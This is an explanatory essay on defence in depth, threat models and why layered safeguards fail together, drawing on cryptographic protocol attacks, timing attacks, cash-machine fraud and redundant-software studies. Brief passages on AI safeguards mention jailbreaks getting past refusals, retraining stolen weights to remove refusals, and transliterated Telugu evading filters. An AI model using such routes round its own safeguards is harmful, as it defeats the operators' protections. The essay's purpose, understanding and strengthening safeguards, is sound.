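# Defence in depth and threat models: why a safeguard holds only against the threats it was designed for

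## Safeguards, threat models and layers: the basic ideas

A safeguard, often called a control in technical standards, is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. A lock on a front door stops a passer-by who tries the handle but not a tenant who has a key. That does not make the lock defective, because it was never meant to keep tenants out. The same principle applies to the filters, access rules and monitoring that companies use around the AI models they run. Evidence that a safeguard works covers the attackers and situations it was designed and tested for, and does not automatically extend to others.

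One safeguard rarely covers everything, so operators combine several. This is called defence in depth, and each safeguard is a layer. The aim is that harm requires more than one layer to fail. The number of layers depends on the threat. If a flat has a lock, a watchful neighbour and a safe bolted to the bedroom floor, a stranger has to get past all three, but the tenant has a key and the neighbour sees him every day, so he only has to get past the safe.

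### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a statement of what needs protection, from whom, with what goal, knowledge, access and resources, and under which assumptions. For the front door, the asset is the contents of the flat, and the attacker is a stranger from the street who wants to take something he can sell. He knows only what he can see from outside. He has access only to the outer face of the door, and his resources are a few minutes and perhaps a screwdriver. Whoever bought the lock also assumed, probably without noticing, that the frame is sound, that the last person out shuts the door, and that only residents hold keys.

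Changing any one of these entries gives a different threat model. A burglar with an hour and a drill differs from the stranger only in resources. A former tenant who kept his key differs in access and knowledge, and perhaps also in goal, if he wants to read somebody's post.

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) advises people who draft the internet's technical standards. It describes a threat model by the capabilities an attacker can use: information, computing power and control of the system. The model identifies the threats that matter and explicitly rules others out, since an attacker with enough determination and resources can defeat nearly every system. The paper's model for the internet assumes that an attacker can read, remove, alter and forge practically any message crossing the network. It also assumes that he does not control the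 computers at either end, because protection is extraordinarily hard once he has taken over one of them.

Rescorla and Korver then sort attacks by the capability each one needs. An attacker who can only read traffic can still collect passwords that travel unencrypted, while some other attacks need only the ability to send. One of their examples is a check used by many firewalls, which discard messages that arrive from outside but carry the address of a machine inside. This is a sensible check against forgery, but it gives no protection when the forger is already inside the firewall.

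A scenario is one concrete way in which a given attacker or fault could cause a given harm, and a single threat model usually contains many. For example, the stranger may force the lock, slip in behind a resident, or pretend to deliver a parcel. The scope of a safeguard is the set of attackers, situations and assumptions covered by the claims made about it. Scope also has to be revised as conditions change. In *Internet Threat Model Evolution*, a working draft and not a standard, Arkko and Farrell (2020) re-examined what the internet guidance had put in and out of scope seventeen years earlier.

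### The full form of a safeguard's claim

With these parts in hand, one can write out what a claim about a safeguard amounts to:

*Against attackers in set A, in situations S, if assumptions E hold, the miss rate is at most p.*

A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful cases in a stated set that it fails to stop. Read strictly, the bound p applies to every kind of attacker in A and every situation in S. A test on a mixed group of attackers gives only the average for that group, which is a weaker result.

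In an invented example, a manufacturer lets 200 people without keys or tools try a lock for five minutes each, and two of them get in. If we ignore the statistical uncertainty in so small a count, the miss rate is 1%. In the full form, A is people without keys or tools, S is a shut and locked door for five minutes, E includes a sound frame, and p is 0.01. A landlord then fits the lock throughout a block of flats and tells the residents that it lets through one intruder in a hundred, which gives p but leaves out A, S and E.

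In this block, one attempted entry in ten comes from a former tenant who kept a key, and the lock stops none of those. It still misses only one in a hundred of the other attempts, as it did on the test bench, but the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, or about eleven in a hundred. If the landlord buys a model that does ten times better on the manufacturer's test, the rate falls only to 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009, or about ten in a hundred. If he had instead kept the old lock and changed the cylinder each time a tenant moved out, the rate would have been about one in a hundred, provided that former tenants are no better at picking locks than anybody else.

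So the number alone misleads people about the level of risk and points them towards the wrong remedy. It also can't be used to compare products tested against different threats. A lock with a miss rate of 1% against passers-by may be worse than one with a miss rate of 5% against professional burglars. A safeguard may still work against some threats outside its scope. A lock might hold up a burglar with a drill for quite some time even if the manufacturer never tested it against drills, but anyone who needs a figure for that has to run a different test.

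### Preventing, detecting, and limiting or repairing

The formula fits the lock because the lock's job is prevention, and when it misses a threat, an intruder gets in. Other safeguards act later. An alarm detects an intruder, a safe limits what they can carry off, and an insurance policy covers part of the loss. *Defense in Depth*, an undated US National Security Agency (NSA) paper on protecting computer networks, bases its advice on the same division, which it calls protect, detect and react. It advises organisations to expect attacks to get through and to have the tools to notice them and recover.

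For an alarm, a miss is an intrusion that nobody notices. Even a low miss rate is worth little unless somebody responds in time, so the assumptions E have to include a person or program that answers the alarm before the intruder has finished. The early literature on information warfare already raised this worry. A chapter of *Defensive Information Warfare*, written from inside government, rates the ability to detect intrusions as they happen as very limited. It adds that damage can occur in an instant, which is why its author wants automated responses. A measure that limits harm needs a different sort of claim, about the size of the loss. An example is the claim that an intruder will not get what is in the safe, whatever else he takes. That claim can hold even when every preventive layer has failed, so measures that limit harm should count as layers too.

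### From battlefields to computer networks

The term "defence in depth" comes from the military. A commander who uses it spreads troops and obstacles far behind the front line and accepts that he will lose some ground. Attackers who break through lose men, supplies and cohesion as they advance, and the defender counter-attacks when they are weakest. At Kursk in 1943, the Red Army wore down a German offensive with a series of prepared lines and then struck back. Military depth delays the attackers, which helps because the defender has reserves to bring up.

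Engineers took the phrase "defence in depth" from the military but use it to mean redundancy. A nuclear power station has several barriers and shutdown systems between the reactor and the public, so that if one fails, another can do its job. The military strategy of tiring an attacker and then counter-attacking has no equivalent for a fault such as a cracked pipe.

Information security adopted both meanings and did not always distinguish between them. In February 2000 the US Joint Staff published a brochure on defence in depth that used the medieval castle as its model. Its short history of castles is a history of changing threats. The wooden keep of the eleventh century could burn, and the tall stone keep that followed in the twelfth held out better but was too passive, so builders added round towers and overhangs from which the garrison could fight back. In the thirteenth century they put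 a second wall around the first. Guards also watched the people inside, since treachery was a common way to take a castle. On this model, an intruder in a computer network who breaks through one barrier meets another, until the attack ends. The NSA still had almost the same wording on its website in 2008. DCSSI's *La défense en profondeur appliquée aux systèmes d'information* (2004) is the French government's guide to the same idea.

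The phrase "until the attack ends" relies on an assumption from the battlefield, that attacking wears the attacker down. A besieging army loses soldiers at every wall, but somebody who probes a computer system from home may lose almost nothing in a failed attempt and can try again in a minute. The NSA's paper partly addresses this by recommending that each layer detect attacks as well as block them. Every attempt then carries some risk of discovery, and a successful one may take more resources than the attacker has. A layer that only blocks is still an obstacle, but a patient attacker loses little by testing it.

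The Joint Staff also warned against simply repeating one method on successive barriers, because that may not work against a variety of attacks. The NSA's paper carries the thought further and assigns a first and a second line of defence to each of five classes of attack:

| Class of attack | First line of defence | Second line of defence |
|---|---|---|
| Passive (listening to traffic) | Encryption of links and networks, concealment of traffic patterns | Applications with built-in security |
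| Active (breaking in over the network) | Defences at the boundary of the internal network | Defences on the computers inside |
| Insider | Physical security, checks on staff | Access controls that verify identity, audits |
| Close-in (physical proximity to the equipment) | Physical security, checks on staff | Countermeasures against surveillance devices |
| Distribution (tampering before delivery) | Trusted development and distribution of software | Integrity checks while the software runs |

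Boundary defences such as firewalls appear in one of the five rows. The paper's example of layering is a pair of nested firewalls, each with intrusion detection. These are two layers against somebody who breaks in over the network, but they may provide no layers against an employee working behind both, except to the extent that the inner firewall restricts what staff can reach. Any such scheme leaves some risk after the safeguards are in place. The Joint Staff called this residual risk and wanted organisations to identify, justify and record it.

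### Reason's Swiss cheese

The best-known picture of layered defence, the Swiss cheese model, comes from the study of accidents. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how James Reason, a British psychologist who worked on human error, arrived at it. In 1987, he and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched a model on a napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew overlapping planes, as he had learned to do from defence in depth in the nuclear industry, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee suggested the comparison with cheese in the early 1990s. The model became famous when Reason simplified his diagram for doctors, who knew less about such models than people in aviation or the nuclear industry did.

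In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compares each defensive layer to a slice of Swiss cheese. A hole in one slice normally does no harm. But the holes keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators switched off one safety system after another. Other holes come from latent conditions, such as a design flaw, an unworkable procedure or chronic understaffing, which can lie dormant for years before combining with an active failure. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target because people can find and fix them before an accident, whereas the specific form of the next slip is hard to foresee.

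Because the holes move, a miss rate measured in March may be wrong by June. The night shift may have lost two people by then, and the assumptions E in the conditional claim may no longer hold, even though the safeguard looks the same.

People who use the Swiss cheese model do not always agree on what its parts represent. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 healthcare quality and safety professionals who considered themselves quite or very familiar with the model. Of these, 52 accepted that a slice can stand for a defence that prevents an error, but only 14 recognised that it can stand for a procedure that reduces an error's consequences. Asked how to make the system safer, 76 chose plugging a hole and 27 chose adding a slice. The respondents were volunteers and nobody had validated the questionnaire, so the exact shares mean little. Still, the gap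 between the two kinds of defence is large, and it fits a habit of thinking about prevention first.

The Swiss cheese model has a more serious limit when applied to security because, as Perneger points out, it directs attention to randomness and away from deliberate action. Reason's wider classification of unsafe acts includes sabotage, as Larouzee and Le Coze note, but in the cheese model the holes line up by chance. Even in hospitals, barriers can share a weakness, and their holes then line up more often than independent holes would, according to a commentary published by AHRQ, the US healthcare research agency. A burglar walks round the building until he finds an open window, and he remembers where it was. An estimate of how often the holes align by accident therefore does not predict how often a burglar will get in.

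### The safeguards around AI systems

The main safeguards for AI models also differ in whom they are meant to stop. Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests for dangerous help, and is aimed first at users who simply ask. Input and output classifiers are separate programs that check what users send and what the model produces. They can block an exchange even after a user has found a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help it should refuse. In monitoring, people or programs watch how a model is used, or what actions it takes, for signs of misuse or misbehaviour that no single message reveals. Access checks restrict who may use a model or its riskier abilities. A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what a program can reach. That program may be an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer. Protection of the weights, the numbers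 that make up a trained model, is meant to stop thieves. Someone who stole the weights could run the model on their own machines without the company's classifiers, monitoring or access checks, and could retrain it until it no longer refuses.

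## Why a guarantee ends where its assumptions end

Cryptographers make more exact claims about their safeguards than most people who protect things, and sometimes they prove those claims. This makes their failures unusually easy to learn from, because one can often point to the line of the argument that stopped being true. When a door lock fails, the buyer and the manufacturer can argue for a long time about what it was supposed to do.

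### The Needham–Schroeder protocol

An authentication protocol is a fixed sequence of messages meant to assure two people on a network of each other's identity before they exchange anything important. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed several, one of which relies on public-key encryption. Each participant has a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, but only Bob can decrypt it.

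Needham and Schroeder assumed that an intruder can put a computer on every communication path and copy, alter, replay or invent messages. They admitted that this might seem extreme, but thought it the only safe view for a designer. They also assumed, in the defender's favour, that nobody can break the encryption, that each participant's own computer is secure, and that the participants "choose to communicate securely".

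The full protocol has seven messages. Four of them fetch public keys from a server, and participants who already hold each other's keys can skip those. The other three do the authentication. They use nonces, which are random numbers that a participant makes up for a single run of the protocol. If Alice wants to talk to Bob, the three messages are:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a nonce, Na, locked with Bob's public key.
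2. Bob sends Alice Na and a nonce of his own, Nb, locked with Alice's public key.
3. Alice sends Bob Nb, locked with Bob's public key.

When Na comes back, Alice knows that Bob has opened her first message, since only he could. When Nb comes back, Bob concludes by the same reasoning that he is talking to Alice. Only Alice and Bob should now know the two nonces, so either person can quote them in later messages as proof of identity.

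Needham and Schroeder ended their paper by warning that protocols like theirs are prone to very subtle errors that are unlikely to show up in normal use, so they asked other researchers to develop ways to verify such protocols.

### One dishonest participant

Needham later helped to develop one himself. In *A Logic of Authentication*, Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) set out rules for what each participant is entitled to believe after each message. Under one rule, if you believe only you and Joe know a secret, you should believe that an encrypted message containing it came from Joe. For the public-key protocol, they started from assumptions such as "Bob believes that Nb is a secret between him and Alice" and applied the rules message by message. They found that Alice and Bob end up with each other's public keys and with shared secrets, which each believes the other accepts as known only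 to the two of them.

The weakness they pointed out was in the messages that fetch the keys. A participant has to assume that the server's reply is recent, but an intruder might replay an old reply containing a key that somebody has since stolen. Timestamps would solve this. Burrows and colleagues also stated near the start of their paper that they allowed for hostile intruders but did not try to deal with "an untrustworthy principal", meaning an untrustworthy participant in the protocol.

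Six years later, Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, considered an intruder who is also a legitimate user of the network. This intruder, Ivan, has his own keys, and other users willingly start sessions with him. The attack begins when Alice starts a session with Ivan.

| Step | Sender | Addressee | Contents | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
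| 1 | Alice | Ivan | Na, Alice's name | Ivan |
| 2 | Ivan, posing as Alice | Bob | Na, Alice's name | Bob |
| 3 | Bob | Alice (Ivan intercepts it) | Na, Nb | Alice |
| 4 | Ivan | Alice | The message from step 3, unchanged | Alice |
| 5 | Alice | Ivan | Nb | Ivan |
| 6 | Ivan, posing as Alice | Bob | Nb | Bob |

Ivan can't open Bob's message in step 3, so he gets Alice to do it for him. She expects a reply from Ivan that contains Na, and she receives one. She takes Nb for Ivan's nonce and sends it back to him, as the protocol requires. Bob now believes that he has a session with Alice. If Bob is a bank, as in Lowe's example, Ivan can quote both nonces and order a transfer of £1,000 from Alice's account to his own.

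The premise that Nb is a secret between Alice and Bob fails in step 5, when Alice gives Nb to Ivan. Alice and Bob have both followed the protocol, and Ivan has not broken any encryption. The inference rules that Burrows and colleagues applied to that premise may be sound, but their conclusion about Bob's session no longer follows. The later paper drops the earlier one's assumption that every participant is honest.

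The repair adds one field, Bob's name, to the two nonces he sends in the protocol's second message. Alice, who is in a session with Ivan, then sees Bob's name where she expects Ivan's and doesn't answer.

Lowe conjectured that the repaired protocol is safe against all attacks except those that exploit properties of the encryption method. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe (1996) then used a program that checks models of communicating systems to show that the protocol is secure for a small number of participants, and proved that the result holds for any number. This still did not cover attacks that exploit the encryption. In *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) objected that earlier proofs for the repaired protocol had treated cryptography as an idealised abstraction without justifying this,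 and gave a proof that holds for actual cryptographic operations.

### Timing attacks

Lowe changed who the attacker was. Later in 1995, Paul Kocher left the attacker much as he had been and changed what he could observe. In systems such as Diffie–Hellman and RSA, which are two widely used public-key methods, a device computes

R = y^x mod n.

The calculation raises y to the power x and keeps the remainder, R, after division by n. An eavesdropper may well know y, n and R, but x is the secret key. The system's security depends on the difficulty of computing x from the other three. With numbers of a suitable size, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer.

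*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, by Kocher, considers an attacker who can also measure how long the device takes. A simple program for this calculation works through x one binary digit at a time. At each step it squares a running result, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies by y. The time a multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers involved.

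Suppose the attacker already knows the first few digits of x. For every y he has seen, he can repeat the calculation up to that point and predict how long the next multiplication would take if the device performed it. Kocher first considers an extreme case in which a few multiplications are very slow. If the device finishes quickly on an input for which the multiplication would have been slow, it must have skipped it, so the digit is 0. If the device is slow on all such inputs, the digit is probably 1. The attacker then moves to the next digit and reuses the same measurements.

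Real differences are much smaller, so the attacker needs statistics. Suppose a calculation has 128 steps, each step adds one unit of variance to the total time, and there is no measurement error. If the attacker guesses a step correctly and subtracts its predicted time from each measurement, 127 units of variance remain. If he guesses wrongly, his predictions are unrelated to what the device did, so subtracting them adds a unit and leaves 129. He can therefore pick the better guess by checking which one leaves less variance.

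Kocher tried this on a 120 MHz personal computer with a secret exponent of 256 binary digits. With 250 measurements at a time, the correct guess left less variance in 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons, or about 88%, slightly better than the 84% he had calculated. An attacker can correct the remaining errors, because after a wrong digit the predictions stop matching the measurements and he can go back. Kocher's timings were very accurate, and an attacker with noisier ones would need more of them. Some of the other attacks in the paper, including those on the Digital Signature Standard and on a common faster version of RSA, were still theoretical. But Kocher (1995) released a draft in *Announce*, a message to the cypherpunks mailing list, before he finished the research, because products in use were potentially at risk.

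This leaves the mathematical problem unsolved, since nobody has a practical way to get x from y, n and R alone. The false assumption was that an attacker gets only those three values.

It is hard to make every calculation take the same time, which is the obvious remedy, because compilers, memory and processors all introduce variations. A program that always performs the optional multiplication still leaks, because the later steps depend on the result. Random delays help only up to a point. The number of measurements an attacker needs grows roughly with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, 1,000 measurements are enough when the device's times have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding random delays with a standard deviation of one second, 100 times as much, raises the number needed to about 100² × 1,000 = 10 million.

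Kocher preferred a technique called blinding. The device multiplies the input by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards. The attacker no longer knows which number the device is working on, so he can't make his predictions. Kocher thought this would work in practice but noted that it isn't a proof, since someone could in theory build a malicious device whose timing reveals the digits anyway. Devices also reveal information through channels other than timing. In *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers*, Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues called attacks that use data from the implementation "side-channel" attacks. They demonstrated three on other ciphers, one using timing and two using other information.

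### How thieves robbed cash machines

Lowe and Kocher were researchers looking for weaknesses. Anderson (1993) asked in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* how criminals had actually stolen money from bank accounts through cash machines. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, studied victims' statements and searched the literature.

The designers of these systems had concentrated on keeping the customer's PIN secret. In the most common design, the bank encrypts the account number with a secret key and derives the PIN from the result. Anyone who gets that key can forge a card for any account, so the designers put great effort into protecting it. Two officials each carried one part of a key to the machine. Banks could also buy a security module, essentially a PC in a safe, which handled keys and PINs so that the bank's own programmers never saw them unencrypted. The designers aimed to make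 systematic fraud impossible unless at least two employees worked together. They assumed that criminals outside the bank would have the skills of a government signals agency.

The criminals Anderson found needed much less. A bank clerk in Hastings issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank didn't believe the customer when she complained, and the thefts came to light only because the clerk confessed. Two men in Winchester stood in queues, watched people type their PINs and picked up their discarded receipts. The receipts showed the full account number, which was enough to make a working copy of the card. In High Wycombe, criminals set up a market stall with a fake card terminal and let customers enter their PINs. Others stole cards from the post, which reportedly accounted for 30% of all payment card losses in the UK.

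Anderson also lists many technical weaknesses of the sort that had worried the equipment makers. Only two of these led to losses, and he thought that both could equally well count as implementation mistakes. He concluded that the industry's threat model was "completely wrong". Designers had adopted military thinking in the 1970s and had worried more about what could happen than about what was likely to happen. They had also assumed that banks would know how to build a secure system from the components they bought.

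Anderson's own evidence makes it less likely that technical attacks were rare because good encryption deterred them, since much of the encryption was poor. At least 1,000 American banks processed their own transactions, but according to the salesmen, only 300 of the processing centres had installed a security module by late 1990. One network of more than forty banks just added a constant to its data, and nobody protested for five years. Criminals with technical skills would have found these easy targets. Still, Anderson had a collection of cases, not a random sample of frauds, and banks outside the United States had good reason to keep theirs quiet. He was also the expert witness for 2,000 customers who sued 13 banks, as he recalled in *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015). His finding that simple attacks dominated is well supported, but his cases do not establish the exact share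 of frauds they made up.

### Three kinds of failure

A full claim has four parts: the attackers A, the situations S, the assumptions E and the miss rate p. A safeguard can fall short of what people rely on it for in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

A safeguard has a defect inside its scope if it misses more than it should even when the attacker is in A, the situation is in S, and every assumption in E is true. For example, one large British bank stored each customer's PIN in encrypted form on the card's magnetic strip, without tying it to the account number. Thieves eventually worked out that they could write somebody else's account number on their own card and then use their own PIN. A PIN is meant to stop people who don't know the victim's PIN, so this attack was within the safeguard's scope. The remedy for such a defect is to repair the safeguard and test it again.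 In this case, the repair was to combine the PIN with the account number before encrypting them, as Visa recommended. Other safeguards can also hide a defect. At one small institution, a programming error gave every customer the same PIN. The staff handled the letters containing the PINs so carefully that none of them ever saw any PIN but their own, and the error went unnoticed for a considerable time.

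A false assumption can defeat a safeguard that is working exactly as designed. A thief with a stolen card and three attempts at its four-digit PIN has about a 1 in 3,333 chance of guessing it. This assumes that he knows nothing about the PIN. In 1992 a bank advised its customers to disguise their PIN as a four-letter word in a grid of random letters and to keep the grid next to the card. Such a grid contains perhaps two dozen words, so the thief's chance rose to about 1 in 8, and better encryption of the PIN would not have lowered it.

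When an assumption is false, one can make it true again, change the design so that it no longer matters, or weaken the claim. The bank could have made its assumption true again by withdrawing its advice. Kocher's blinding changes the design: the device's timing still varies, but the attacker lacks the information needed to exploit it. The 1978 paper's protocol for conventional encryption, in which both sides share one key, relied on old conversation keys staying secret. After critics pointed out that someone who obtained an old key could go on impersonating its owner, *Authentication Revisited* presented a solution. Managers can also make an assumption false without changing the technology. One bank kept thefts low by requiring two people to control unissued cards and PINs, but losses rose tenfold after a circular to all branches abolished the rule to save money.

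The clerk in Hastings is an example of an attacker outside the scope. A PIN protects an account against people who don't have it, but he could have the bank produce a valid card. Making PINs longer or harder to guess would not have stopped him. The bank needs a new threat model that includes such an attacker, and then a safeguard that works against him, such as a rule that no employee can issue a card alone. If the safeguard costs too much, the bank can accept the risk, but should record it as residual risk.

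Whether a failure counts as a false assumption or an attacker outside the scope depends partly on how the claim is worded. "All participants are honest" can be an entry in E or a restriction on A. Lowe's attack exploits a false assumption on the first reading and comes from an attacker outside the scope on the second. Either way, the choice is between admitting only honest people to the network, which is hopeless if the network is large, and changing the protocol to tolerate dishonest ones.

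### Outside the scope, a safeguard may still help

A cryptographic safeguard may still help against threats it wasn't designed for. Lowe's attack deceives Bob, the responder, but not Alice, who wanted a session with Ivan and got one. Random delays don't stop a timing attack in principle, but they seriously hinder an attacker who can collect only a few thousand measurements. Kocher suggested varying the secret exponent from one calculation to the next in a way that leaves the result unchanged. He added that this also "may be helpful" against attacks that use electromagnetic radiation or changes in power consumption. He had good reason to think so, since the digits an attacker is trying to read would change each time, but he presented no measurements.

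Outside the scope in which a safeguard was tested, about all anyone can claim is that it may still work. Similarly, a certificate can guarantee that an AI classifier's answer will stay the same under small changes to the input. The answer may well survive larger changes too, but the certificate doesn't cover them.

A long period without incidents doesn't show that a safeguard holds outside its assumptions, unless capable people are known to have been trying to break it. Anderson says criminals took fifteen years to see that they could use their own PIN with another person's account number, though the flaw had been there the whole time. He also notes that organised crime in many countries ignored cash machines for years, and that losses jumped once it took an interest.

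### Can scope excuse any failure?

If every safeguard has a scope, it is reasonable to worry that whoever sells or operates one can excuse any failure by saying the attack was outside its scope. The British banks, for example, could blame somebody else whatever the evidence. When customers complained about withdrawals they hadn't made, the banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives had robbed them. The banks also argued that a fault in their computers would produce disputed withdrawals all over the country, whereas most took place near the customer's home or work, so the customer must have been careless. But thefts by staff at the local branch produce the same pattern.

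An exclusion counts only if it was on record before the failure. Burrows and colleagues excluded dishonest participants in print in 1989, so anyone who planned to use the protocol among strangers could have seen then that the analysis didn't cover that use. Needham and Schroeder's 1978 paper is less clear. They offered their services to participants who choose to communicate securely. Ivan does not, so perhaps he is outside the scope. But Alice and Bob do, and Bob ends up deceived about whom he is talking to, which the protocol should prevent. On that reading, Lowe found a plain defect. When the wording allows both readings, the broader one seems the fairer basis for judging the claim, because people who rely on a safeguard cannot know about an exclusion that nobody spelled out.

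A threat model can be too narrow even if its scope is stated openly. A bank's threat model for cash machines is too narrow if it leaves out dishonest clerks. Banks in the English-speaking world dismissed about 1% of their staff every year for disciplinary reasons, often for petty theft. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 employees that issued cards and PINs through its branches might expect staff to steal them about twice every working day.

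One can judge whether a scope is too narrow by asking what its designers knew or could easily have found out. Anderson took a procedure for this from the engineering of safety-critical systems such as aircraft. The specification should list every way the system might fail, including every relevant reported incident, and give a strategy for each. Independent experts should assess the specification, and the certifiers should test whether people with the assumed level of skill can operate the equipment. Such a list would have prevented the Winchester fraud, because a dismissed technician in New York had used the same trick several years earlier and it was on record.

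The designers whose products Kocher attacked deserve a milder judgement. He showed that unintended variations in timing could reveal an entire key. Before that, people knew that timing could leak information, but intuition suggested it would reveal only a little about the key. Ignoring timing was an understandable mistake in 1990 but much harder to excuse in 2000.

Regulators can also decide who pays for fraud separately from what a safeguard is designed to cover. In the United States, the Federal Reserve required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer had committed fraud. Some customers abused this, at an estimated cost of $15,000 a year to the average bank, but Anderson credits the rule with encouraging banks to invest in better security. Under such a rule, a bank that defines the scope of its PIN system narrowly still has to pay for most of the fraud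 outside that scope.

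## How layers combine, and why failure rates rarely multiply

Operators who add a second layer often estimate the gain by multiplying the layers' miss rates. By this product rule, two layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases would together miss 1%, and a third layer of the same quality would reduce that to 0.1%.

The rule is correct if the layers miss cases independently, so that learning that layer A has missed a case tells you nothing about whether layer B will miss it too. Without that assumption, the formula is

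P(A and B both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed).

The product rule replaces the last term with B's ordinary miss rate, which is measured on all sorts of cases. In a stack, however, B only matters on the cases that A lets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that B still helps as long as it stops some of those cases. Layers that often fail together can therefore still add protection, but less than the multiplication suggests.

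Some layers can't detect a given attack. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use invented figures for an insurer's AI assistant. When a user tries to talk the assistant out of its instructions, the model refuses 60% of the time, a filter on the input catches 70% of attempts and a filter on the output catches 50%. If these layers are independent, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% of attempts succeed. But a request for a file the user has no right to see passes all three every time. Only access control on the documents stops it, so an operator with all four layers has just one against that threat. Layers that can detect an attack may also fail in the same cases. If the input filter can't interpret Telugu written in Latin letters, the output filter probably can't either.

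### Some cases are hard for every layer

Two layers can also fail together even when they share no parts and their builders have never met. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. NASA was interested in flight-control software, and the idea was to have several teams write the same program separately, then take a vote on the programs' outputs.

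Let the difficulty t of a case be the probability that a layer built for the job misses it. Eckhardt and Lee think of t as a share: out of all the programmers who might have written the program, it is the proportion whose version would fail on that input. Two teams that work separately are two independent draws from this population, so both layers miss a case of difficulty t with probability t × t. The joint miss rate is the average of this over all the cases that arrive:

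joint miss rate = mean of t² = (mean of t)² + variance of t.

The last step rearranges the definition of variance. The mean of t is the miss rate of a single layer, so the product rule gives (mean of t)², which is too low by the variance of t. Variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all cases are equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Their example uses two coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If somebody picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give, because the coins face the same condition even though neither influences the other.

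The effect is much larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose that 90% of harmful cases are easy and a layer misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and a layer misses 90% of those. A single layer then misses 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 13.5% of all cases. For two layers the product rule gives 0.135² = 1.8%. The true joint rate is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 8.3%, more than four times as high. More layers of the same kind hardly help:

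| Number of layers | Product rule | True miss rate | Miss rate if every case is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 13.5% | 90% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 7.3% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.0045% | 5.9% | 59% |

The first layer removes nearly all the easy cases, so two-thirds of the cases it lets through are hard. The second layer misses 13.5% of cases when tested alone, but about 62% of those that get past the first. After both layers, 97% of the remaining cases are hard.

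The last column shows the results when an attacker knows which cases are hard and sends only those. With two layers, 81% of his attempts succeed, although neither layer has become any worse. The product rule gives the right answer here because all his cases are equally difficult, but it has to use each layer's 90% failure rate on hard cases rather than the 13.5% in the operator's test report.

In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples of programs that vote, an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and almost 99% of inputs cause no failure in any programmer's version. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with their assumed spread of difficulty it takes seventeen programs. Adding programs can even make a vote less reliable, because a larger vote is more likely to fail on inputs that most programmers get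 wrong. Safeguards avoid this problem if any one of them can block a case by itself.

The formula describes the average over many pairs of separately built layers. A particular pair may do better, especially if its designers made the two layers work in different ways. Suppose that 10% of cases are still hard for each layer, but no case is hard for both. Then 80% of cases are easy for both layers, and 20% are hard for one and easy for the other. The joint miss rate is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 1.1%, which is lower than the 1.8% given by the product rule. An attacker who sends only the worst cases for this pair gets through 4.5% of the time instead of 81%. For any particular pair, the variance in the formula becomes the covariance of the two layers' difficulties, which can be negative. Testing each layer alone would not reveal this improvement, because each still misses 13.5% of cases.

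### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Eckhardt and Lee had to assume how difficulty varies because there was little data. Knight and Leveson soon supplied some in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two American universities write 27 programs to the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases to be included.

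Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance, and on some inputs eight failed at once. In their 1986 journal paper, Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

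*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives figures that show how much correlated failures reduced the benefit of combining programs. An average program failed on 700 inputs in a million, and an average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about 1.5 in a million at most. Three programs were therefore about 18 times as reliable as one, while the product rule predicted a factor of more than 450.

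Algirdas Avizienis, the best-known advocate of the voting method, and his former students objected that the programmers in the experiment were students working without a proper development process, and that better practice would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. A later NASA study with 20 programs, which used a development method close to the one the critics favoured, also found that failures were not independent. The two studies are good evidence against assuming independence in general, but they don't show how far failures will depart from independence in a different task.

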